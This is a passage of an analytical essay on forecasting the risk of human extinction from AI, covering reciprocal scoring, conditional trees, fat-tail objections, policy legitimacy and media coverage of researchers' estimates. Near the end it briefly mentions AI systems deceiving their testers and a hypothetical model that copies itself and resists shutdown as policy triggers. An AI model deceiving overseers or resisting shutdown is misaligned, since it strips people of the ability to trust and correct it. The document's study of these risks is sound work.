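Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, including the price of oil, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. They recruited participants online, randomly assigned them to three groups and kept 1,284 after exclusions. Each group had five $100 prizes, which went to the people closest to the real outcomes in one group, to the people closest to a panel of superforecasters in another, and to people drawn at random in the control group. The errors below are group medians, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better.

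| Group | People | Error of middle estimate | Error over five estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring when the researchers compared only each person's middle estimate. It did slightly worse when they compared the whole range from the 5th to the 95th percentile (*p* = 0.03). Each group's standard error was about 0.05, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 on the main measure, which is about half of the improvement from ordinary scoring over no scoring.

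This is good evidence that people will work for a prize that depends on other people's forecasts, but it was an easy test of the method. The instructions told participants that superforecasters were very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The superforecasters competed on real outcomes, so the forecasts participants were trying to match were tied to reality. When two teams forecast extinction, each tries to match the other's forecasts, and there is no outcome to tie either team's forecasts to reality.

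Their other study, in the summer of 2020, was closer to the intended use. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19, and how many there would be if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies. The word "immediately" matters because governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are high. A forecaster told only to suppose that a mandate passes may therefore expect more deaths, even if she thinks masks save lives.

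The teams ranked the policies very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.83). They expected the most from a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. Their combined forecast was that this package would save over 40,000 lives in 2020. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single measure.

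They did much worse on total deaths. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. They had given only a 5% chance that deaths would exceed 300,000 in all of 2021. A forecaster who expected totals this high would probably have lost money by reporting them, because her answer would have been so far from the other team's median.

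Afterwards, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey, and seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs. On average, they put the difference at about 15%, far smaller than the disagreement about extinction by AI. Their reasons are more worrying than the size of the difference. Seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four thought the other team might be biased.

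### What better predictors of others thought about the risks

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in the XPT and found that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If people who are good at predicting others' views are also good at predicting events, this finding supports the superforecasters' low figures.

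A more mundane explanation is that people with low estimates predict the group well because most of the group also has low estimates. Suppose five forecasters put a risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%, and each guesses that the group's median equals her own estimate. The median is 0.4%, so the first three miss it by at most 0.3 percentage points, while the other two miss it by 2.6 and 19.6. The first three would still be the best predictors of the group if the true risk were 20%. Something like this may have happened in the XPT, where most estimates were low and the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Accuracy on the resolved questions, which doesn't depend on other forecasters' views, was almost unrelated to views on risk.

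### A forecaster who disagrees with the group

A forecaster who believes the risk is 3% but expects the other team's median to be 0.4% has an incentive under reciprocal scoring to report 0.4%. If she reports 3%, she expects a penalty of (0.03 − 0.004)², or 0.000676. If she reports 0.4%, she expects none. Under a Brier score on the real outcome, reporting 0.4% instead of 3% would raise her expected penalty by the same amount.

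If she also cares about the truth, she will compromise. By the formula above, she reports 1.7% if she cares equally about the truth and the prize, and about 0.7% if she cares nine times as much about the prize.

The result can mislead the organisers. Suppose that 25 of the 41 people on each team believe the probability is 3%, but everyone expects the other team to say 0.4% and cares only about the prize. Everyone reports 0.4%, so both medians are 0.4% and everyone wins the full prize. The organisers see two independent teams agree exactly on a number that most of their members don't believe.

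Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias in one another. That is plausible for questions like the ones they built their records on. It may even make sense for the worried forecaster to treat the others' 0.4% as evidence and lower her own estimate. But if she has heard their arguments and still believes 3%, she has good reason to expect them to keep disagreeing with her.

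Karger and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that two teams may agree because they share misconceptions. The scoring does not penalize a bias that both teams share. If a percentage scale made everyone's answers a thousand times too high, for example, both medians would rise together and nobody would lose any of the prize.

Published estimates create a further problem. The same paper calls it critical that forecasters don't know in advance what the other team believes, and says that the method breaks down if they can take lazy shortcuts. We can see why by adding a published figure to the 2021 model. Say that everyone knows of a published median of 5%, while a forecaster's own research suggests 1%. She considers them equally good evidence, so her best estimate is 3%. She expects the other team's research to average 3% too, but she also expects its members to move towards 5%, since they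 know that everyone has seen that number. If everyone reasons this way, and λ is the share of her concern that goes to the truth rather than the prize, she reports

5 − 4λ/(1 + λ) per cent.

She reports 3% if she cares only about the truth (λ = 1), 3.7% if she cares equally about the truth and the prize, 4.6% if she gives the truth a tenth of the weight, and 5% if she cares only about the prize. A tournament that paid well for matching others could therefore repeat the last published median even if most participants had found evidence against it. In a similar tournament now, the XPT's medians would be the obvious numbers to match.

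### Asking for two answers

The simplest reply to these objections is to ask forecasters for both their own probability and their prediction of the other team's answer. Karger and colleagues call this shadowing, because the second question accompanies every question about a distant event. The worried forecaster can then give 3% as her own belief and 0.4% as her prediction, and the organisers can see from the gap that she considers herself unusual.

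This removes her reason to misreport, but it also means she isn't rewarded for reporting her own belief accurately. The same is true of most of the XPT's published estimates of extinction. Astral Codex Ten accepts this, and argues that at some point we have to trust people with good track records to be honest when they have no incentive either way. That seems fair, since nobody gained by lying. But because those estimates weren't rewarded, reciprocal scoring could have improved them only if the work of predicting others' answers also changed forecasters' own minds.

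Karger and colleagues describe an older method, choice-matching, that does reward a person's own answer. Each person picks an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Her score depends partly on the predictions of others who picked the same answer. If she believes 3% but says 0.4%, she is scored partly on the predictions of people who she thinks misjudge the group. The method needs its own assumptions about which beliefs people share, and it can only make answers more honest.

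Organisers could also ask participants to predict each camp's answers separately. Scoblic and colleagues proposed this for American debates about China, in which they distinguished four schools of thought. For AI, a participant could predict both the experts' median and the superforecasters' median. Accurate predictions would show that the participant understands both groups, which is useful in a debate where each side thinks the other hasn't understood it. They wouldn't show which side is right.

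### Conditional trees

Organisers can also keep ordinary scoring and change the questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends conditional forecasts for very long-run questions, where a market can't settle on a decent estimate. A conditional tree starts from such a question and branches on nearer-term events whose outcomes would change the answer. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how high they would rate the long-run risk if it happened.

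The 2022 paper by Karger and colleagues uses an invented example to contrast a useful condition with a useless one. Forecasters give a 45% chance that annual world economic growth exceeds 15% by 2045 if AI does well on a software test by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. They give 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series. The paper's evidence ratio is the difference between the average forecasts under a condition's two outcomes, divided by the typical spread among forecasters within each outcome (plus a small constant). If the spread were 10 percentage points, the software test would score about 3.5 and the Red Sox zero. A high ratio means forecasters agree on how the outcome would change their forecasts, but they could all be wrong about that.

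In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried the approach on AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events would most change their estimate of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100. They wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about AI risk, spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one that passed this first round.

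To measure how informative a question is, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that she expects the answer to remove. One superforecaster put extinction by AI at 0.1%. He saw a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would shut many people out of things like voting or their bank accounts, in which case he would raise his estimate to 10%. The calculation goes as follows:

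1. If the event doesn't happen, his estimate has to fall to about 0.05%, so that the average of his two possible estimates is still 0.1%.
2. The information gained from moving from *p* to *r* is *r* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)). That is 0.367 if the event happens and 0.00015 if it doesn't.
3. Weighted by their chances, these add up to about 0.00198.
4. His original uncertainty is −0.001 ln 0.001 − 0.999 ln 0.999, or 0.00791. The question is therefore worth 25% of the maximum to him.

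McCaslin and colleagues compared the new questions with popular questions about AI from the websites Metaculus and Manifold. Here are some of the average scores:

| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, bank accounts and the like by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
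| An AI passes a particular Turing test by 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The factor of nine deserves little weight. The 3.55% in the table is an average over eight people, one of whom scored 25%, and without him it would be about 0.5%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in their main survey. The same eight people helped choose the questions in the first round and rated them in the second, which favours the questions they already liked. The popular questions had a different purpose, since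 people forecast them out of interest, whether or not the answers would be evidence about extinction. The study shows more convincingly that experts care about subjects the platforms neglect. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions and 7% of those on the platforms.

The work was also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest fewer questions per interview, or using language models or crowds for part of it.

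A question that is informative to one camp may be nearly useless to the other. The most informative question worried experts saw was whether the world would still lack any safely aligned general AI by 2070. They rated it at 14.7% of the maximum, while the superforecasters rated it at 0.37%. On average, that outcome would raise the experts' estimates of extinction and lower the superforecasters', which could leave the two groups further apart. The superforecasters' estimates might fall because they would take the outcome as a sign that no general AI existed at all.

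Conditional trees don't remove the unscorable judgement either. In 2030, organisers can score a forecaster's prediction about whether AI will have shut people out of voting, but not her estimate that the risk of extinction would rise to 10% if it had. McCaslin and colleagues propose at least checking whether she then changes her mind as she said she would. There is some reason to doubt that forecasters will do so, because between July 2023 and the first half of 2024 one superforecaster raised his estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, years before the first questions were due to resolve. McCaslin and colleagues think recent events or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios may have caused these changes.

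In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question to the public, along with the four most informative indicators and a pair of conditional questions for each indicator. The series closes in July 2100.

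## What a single probability leaves out, and whether it should guide policy

A tournament question needs a yes-or-no answer before anyone can score it. For example, forecasters might estimate the probability that a single outbreak will kill more than 10 million people in the next fifty years. A forecaster who says 10% gets the same score whether the outbreak kills 11 million people or a billion, but a government preparing for a pandemic needs to know how likely a billion deaths are.

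Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, makes this objection to tournaments. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) accept that forecasters can sometimes estimate the chance that a quantity exceeds a threshold. They consider such estimates useless for managing risk when the quantity has a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but so large that they dominate the average. In a typical fat tail, the chance of more than *x* deaths falls in proportion to *x*^(−α), and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Cirillo and Taleb had earlier estimated α to be below 1 for pandemics, which makes the theoretical average number of deaths infinite. Even at an α of about 1.13, an average would need 10^14 observations to be as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve.

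Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a formula for the difference between the probability and the harm. If *P*(*x*) is the chance of more than *x* deaths, the expected deaths from pandemics above a threshold *K* are

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards.

A tournament question about the threshold measures only *P*(*K*). Two hypothetical forecasters might both give a 10% chance that a pandemic kills more than 10 million people, while A thinks the tail is thin (α = 3) and B thinks it is fat (α = 0.5). The integral stops at 8 billion deaths, roughly the world's population.

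| Deaths | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million | 10% | 10% |
| More than 100 million | 0.01% | 3.2% |
| More than 800 million | 1 in 5 million | 1.1% |
| Everyone | 1 in 5 billion | 0.35% |
| Expected deaths | 1.5 million | 56 million |

The first term of the formula is 1 million for both forecasters. The integral adds half a million for A and about 55 million for B. About half of B's total comes from the 0.35% chance that everyone dies. Scoring the 10-million question could not distinguish the two forecasters, although B has reason to spend 37 times as much on prevention.

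The objection is much weaker for extinction. Extinction kills everyone, so people who agree on its probability also agree on the expected deaths among those now alive. A global catastrophe, as FRI defines it, kills between 800 million and 8 billion people, so for a given probability the expected deaths can differ by at most a factor of ten. Organisers can also ask about several thresholds, as the XPT did, and A and B would then give very different answers. But those answers would differ on much rarer events, for which calibration is hard to check.

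Taleb and his co-authors also argue that a modest error in a probability can produce a very large error in the estimated size of a disaster. This matters more to planners, because someone building a dyke or stocking a hospital starts from a tolerable probability and asks how large a disaster to prepare for. On B's figures, there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a billion people. If B's probabilities are all twice as high as they should be, the correct threshold for a 1% chance is 250 million deaths. With A's thinner tail, the same mistake would change the threshold only from 22 million to 17 million. An organiser can avoid this problem by fixing the number of deaths and asking for the probability, but a planner needs to estimate the number of deaths.

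### Whether precaution can do without probabilities

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that superforecasting never had the goal Taleb attributes to it. The American intelligence community sponsored the original tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the question writers chose events they considered 10% to 90% likely. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but nobody had tested how rare events must be for that to happen.

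They argue that the two programmes are complementary. A good forecaster catches more real threats for a given number of false alarms, while a policymaker decides how many false alarms are acceptable. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch 84% of real threats also raise the alarm over 50% of harmless ones, and ordinary forecasters who catch as many raise it over 67%. The illustration is meant for events of middling probability, and the results are much less encouraging when real threats are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 possible threats are real. Both groups would catch 84 of them, and the ordinary forecasters would raise about 6,600 false alarms. The superforecasters would raise 4,950, which is far fewer but still about 59 for every real threat they caught.

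Taleb's alternative is precaution. He and his co-authors compare it to getting off a plane, while you still can, if you doubt the pilot's skill. They want evidence that something is safe before society accepts it, but only when the risk is systemic and multiplies as it spreads, like a contagious disease. Tetlock and colleagues object that someone can tell a worst-case story about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Anyone who dismisses some of these stories as too far-fetched is relying on a probability, even if they don't state it.

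Taleb and colleagues don't really answer this in their 2023 rejoinder. They say that understanding a distribution isn't the same as forecasting, and that the concept of false positives isn't useful in insurance. Knowing which risks can multiply shortens the list of things to worry about, because it excludes those that can't, such as car accidents. But many risks remain, and a government that can't afford to prevent all of them has to judge which are more likely.

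Their better point is a demand for evidence that improved probabilities help anyone decide. They ask what practical difference it would make to revise the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had offered a different example, a president whose estimate of a pandemic in 2020 rises from 1% to 10% after briefings in the autumn of 2019. Whether a revision matters depends on the decision. If precautions cost $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of losses, they are worth buying when the probability is above 5%. The president's revision crosses that line and the other one doesn't. The example is still hypothetical, and neither side produced a real decision that better forecasts of a rare disaster had improved. (They did exchange challenges about money. Tetlock's side asked for the performance of Taleb's investment strategies, and Taleb's asked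 why good forecasters aren't rich. The answers would tell us little about extinction.)

### Whether a number can justify a restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor have a political objection that would still apply to a forecast that happened to be right. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they reason roughly as follows:

1. A liberal government must justify its policies to the people whose freedom they limit, especially when the costs are high and fall on some people more than others.
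2. The justification can't rest on a controversial belief that reasonable people may reject.
3. A forecaster who has only her own judgement can't give the government reasons to pass on to the public.
4. So the government shouldn't restrict people on the strength of her number.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly. Companies and researchers who benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a risk that nobody can demonstrate to them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't extend the argument to private decisions, and they think forecasts may help companies.

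The argument is convincing when a probability is the only justification offered. A minister who told a company only that the median forecast of 80 forecasters was 0.38% would not have given it a reason for a restriction. But few people defend a restriction by citing only a median. A minister could point to experiments in which AI systems deceived their testers, and explain why such deception might get worse as the systems become more capable. Citizens can examine that reasoning and reject it. The reasoning then has to justify the restriction, and the probability summarises how convincing someone finds that reasoning.

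The second step can also be used against people who oppose restrictions. Reasonable people can reject the belief that advanced AI is safe, and they will bear the risk if governments permit it. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that restrictions need a justification and that permission needs none, or much less. That view is common in liberal politics, but governments don't apply it everywhere; for example, they require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

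Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they write that they don't think forecasters mean to mislead, and that quantitative forecasts are generally a good thing. Narayanan advises FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They hope to persuade policymakers, rather than forecasters, that no validated method supports estimates of extinction risk.

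### When the stakes are enormous

People usually use a probability in a decision by multiplying it by the value of the outcome. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he calculates that if mathematicians can lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.001 × 8.2 billion). He accepts this as a reason for mathematicians to work on AI safety, and says he is far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk.

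Some people count everyone who might ever be born as a victim of extinction. If that means a trillion people, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth a million lives, and almost any proposal to reduce extinction risk is worth more than almost any other use of the money. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs everything else. They say that even counting only people now alive, a 1% risk could still seem to justify stopping AI development.

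A 1% risk isn't Pascalian, though. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The multiplication is more likely to go wrong because of an error in the policy's estimated effect. Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of extinction, and a well-meant project could raise the risk by as much. If Gowers thought a project had a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 49% chance of raising it by 0.1 points, the expected benefit would shrink from eight million lives to about 160,000. If the chances were reversed, the expected effect would be harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably increase existential risk, so multiplying by larger stakes would make them more opposed to restrictions.

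Their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, doesn't reject expected-value reasoning in general, and credits it with showing how badly governments have prepared for pandemics. A 2019 report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At that rate, preparing the whole world would cost about $8–16 billion a year. Assuming that such a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year and that preparation would prevent a tenth of the deaths, each life saved would cost $100,000 to $320,000. If the chance is only 0.1%, the cost rises to between $1 million and $3.2 million, which many rich countries would still consider worth paying. The case for preparation therefore holds even if the probability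 estimate is far off, and experience with past outbreaks gives some idea of what preparation achieves.

### Confidence, and the policies a forecast assumes

Two forecasts of 3% can justify different decisions if one deserves more confidence than the other. Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser separate confidence in an estimate into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate is likely to change as new information arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence behind forecasts of extinction by AI is unreliable and that reasonable opinions about the risk differ widely.

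A government that can wait before acting needs to know how much new evidence could change a forecaster's probability, as well as the probability itself. For a decision that has to be made today and can't be changed, the probability may be enough, because it already takes the forecaster's uncertainty into account. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and would prevent a $100 billion disaster that has a 3% chance of happening. The expected loss without the precaution is $3 billion, so the government shouldn't buy it. Now suppose that a study could finish before the disaster strikes, with a 10% chance of raising the estimate to 30% and a 90% chance of lowering it to zero. The estimate is still 3%, because 0.1 × 30% is 3%. But the government can now wait and buy the precaution only if the study raises the estimate. Its expected cost falls to 0.1 × $5 billion, or $0.5 billion, so the study is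 worth up to $2.5 billion. A government that knew only the 3% estimate couldn't tell which situation it was in.

Evidence that will arrive soon doesn't seem likely to change estimates of the risk of extinction by AI very much. In the conditional-tree study by McCaslin and colleagues, even an unusually informative question would have reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by only about 6% on average.

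A single figure also hides what the forecaster expects governments to do. One reader of Hanania remarked that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or curb dangerous AI. It would then be a mistake to conclude from their low estimates that regulation is unnecessary. Consider a forecaster who puts the risk at 5% without regulation and 0.5% with it, and who thinks regulation is 90% likely. Her overall estimate is

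0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%.

A government that read "about 1%" and decided not to regulate would raise the risk to 5%.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thinks the problem is worse for AI than for other risks. We can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact as if nobody would try to deflect it, and we can describe a future in which nobody cuts emissions to limit climate change. AI has no obvious equivalent baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. The reader concludes that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, because organisers can describe two specific policies and ask for the risk under each, though forecasters may still disagree about what companies would do anyway.

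### How people read "more than 10%"

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly supported him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

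Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explained that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not an official Anthropic estimate, and that he considered the risk from current models low. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared the figure to an American football team's odds of reaching the playoffs. Xataka's *Están jugando con nuestras vidas* called it meaningless because, without evidence, it could equally well be 90% or 0%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Her article also gave the deadline as 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036.

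Axios thought that Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction within ten years meant different things to people inside and outside the laboratories. Among AI researchers, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outside, it sounds like a safety report, and nobody would board a plane if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Axios listed Hubinger's estimate alongside a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly", which covers much more than extinction. AI Impacts' latest median for AI researchers was also 10%, but it included permanent disempowerment and set no date, so Hubinger is far more pessimistic than the median researcher.

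This problem affects policymakers as well as journalists. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer people to say plainly that they are worried.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) gives similar advice to people who work at AI companies. He thinks the public assumes that a percentage from an alignment researcher reflects expertise and evidence, when nobody has either for extinction by AI. He wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

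Leaving out Hubinger's number would have prevented some of these misreadings, but readers would have learned less about what he believes. "AI could kill all humans" is compatible with a chance of one in a million, and readers could tell from the number that he didn't mean that. Xataka was therefore wrong to treat it as interchangeable with 0%, though it isn't good evidence that he is right. He could have made that limitation clearer by adding how he arrived at the figure and how far his colleagues disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, came closer to doing this in a BBC interview quoted in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). He called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

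### The case for stating a number anyway

A product manager at Metaculus, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, made the same complaint about their word "negligible" that Scott Alexander made about "unlikely". Numbers also show how people's views would change. In the manager's example, one person puts extinction by AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given this a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, moves to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a starting estimate of at least one in 100,000. This mistake is itself an argument for numbers, since nobody could have found it if the two had said "negligible" and "serious".

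The manager also argued that giving numbers makes people accountable, since we can see who is repeatedly wrong about the progress of AI. That works for near-term forecasts. It helps with extinction forecasts only if we can use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose long-range estimates to trust, and we couldn't do that in the XPT.

In his interview with Rodriguez, Karger defended the XPT's numbers as a shared starting point. People at congressional hearings on AI tend to assume that the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large. With published estimates, they can at least say whether they are more or less worried than the experts and explain why. He compared this to the surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used since the 1960s to track expectations about inflation. A long series of extinction estimates would likewise show how opinion changes, but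 economists can also compare inflation forecasts with actual inflation to see how good the forecasters are.

Karger partly agreed with people who doubt that such forecasts are useful. He said a policymaker can hardly rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online, and will find it easier to use analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a decision. He thought there was less evidence that subjective forecasts are useful than that weather forecasts are.

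In an online debate about whether forecasting deserves its funding, FRI's chief executive also conceded that the work's impact had fallen far short of what he had hoped, that finding accurate forecasters on AI was still a big challenge, and that forecasts rarely fitted decision-makers' needs closely enough. He said that forecasts had influenced AI companies' safety policies and had been used to advise senior American security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In one modest public example, the XPT's forecasts helped persuade a foundation to fund better tests of AI capabilities, because participants expected AI systems to master most existing tests within a few years. The confidential influence may well be real, but it doesn't help answer the legitimacy argument, because citizens can't inspect forecasts that reach officials in private.

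Katja Grace's argument that policy already rests on unstated guesses also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments reject restrictions on AI development. They write that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015% for that label. They haven't claimed that the risk is 0.015%, and they could oppose restrictions at a much higher figure if they thought restrictions would backfire. Still, their advice wouldn't make sense at every level of risk, and it would be easier to assess if they said what level would change it.

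### What governments could use instead

One option is to publish a range. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave figures from 0.25% to 12%, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting 3% alone. A range doesn't settle what a government should do, because a cautious minister will look at the top and a sceptical one at the bottom. But sometimes every figure in the range supports the same decision. Another of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, which is to try to lower the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

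An analyst can check this by calculating how high the risk would have to be for a policy to pay off, which is

cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × value of what would be lost).

The table values 8 billion lives at $1 million each and leaves out future generations. All its figures are invented.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.0125% |
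| Stricter security at AI companies | $100 billion | 1% | 0.125% |
| Halting AI development for decades | $100 trillion | 50% | 2.5% |

Someone who accepts these assumptions should support the first two policies whether they use the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the experts' 3%. The choice of estimate matters only for the third policy. But if stricter security removed 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, its threshold would rise to 1.25%, and the choice would matter for that policy too. Forecasts of how much a policy would change the risk may therefore be more useful than another estimate of the risk itself, though they are no easier to check. FRI's chief executive says decision-makers often find these forecasts the most helpful.

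Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* they propose making society more resilient to catastrophes and making it a policy goal in its own right to reduce uncertainty. Better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks would be worth having whatever happens with AI. But a reader of their earlier essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A government that accepts only policies that would help at negligible risk acts as if the probability were zero. If the true risk were 10%, better hospitals and backups might be worthwhile but still leave most of the danger.

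Harford suggests thinking in scenarios. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners had carefully forecast world demand for computing power but hadn't considered that people might get it from laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. The forecast could have been perfectly accurate without helping the company. Scenarios are good at revealing omissions like this, but a government that has ten scenarios and enough money to prepare for two still has to judge which are likely.

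Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harms caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of 10% of humanity. The systems put the probability of that last outcome at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its panel about losses from cybercrime and about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. If small and large disasters have the same causes, the sizes of the small ones would also help to estimate how fat the tail is, which Taleb wants to know, though titotal's extrapolation from terrorism is a reason to be cautious about such estimates.

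Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones, provided the question measures something that matters. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that probability but objected to describing the milestone as matching human intelligence, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

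Governments could tie policies to specific warning signs in advance. A law might impose strict controls on AI companies once independent testers find that a model can copy itself and resist being shut down. Citizens could examine the trigger and the reasons for it, and nobody would have to agree on the probability of extinction first. Choosing the trigger still takes judgement about which events are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act.
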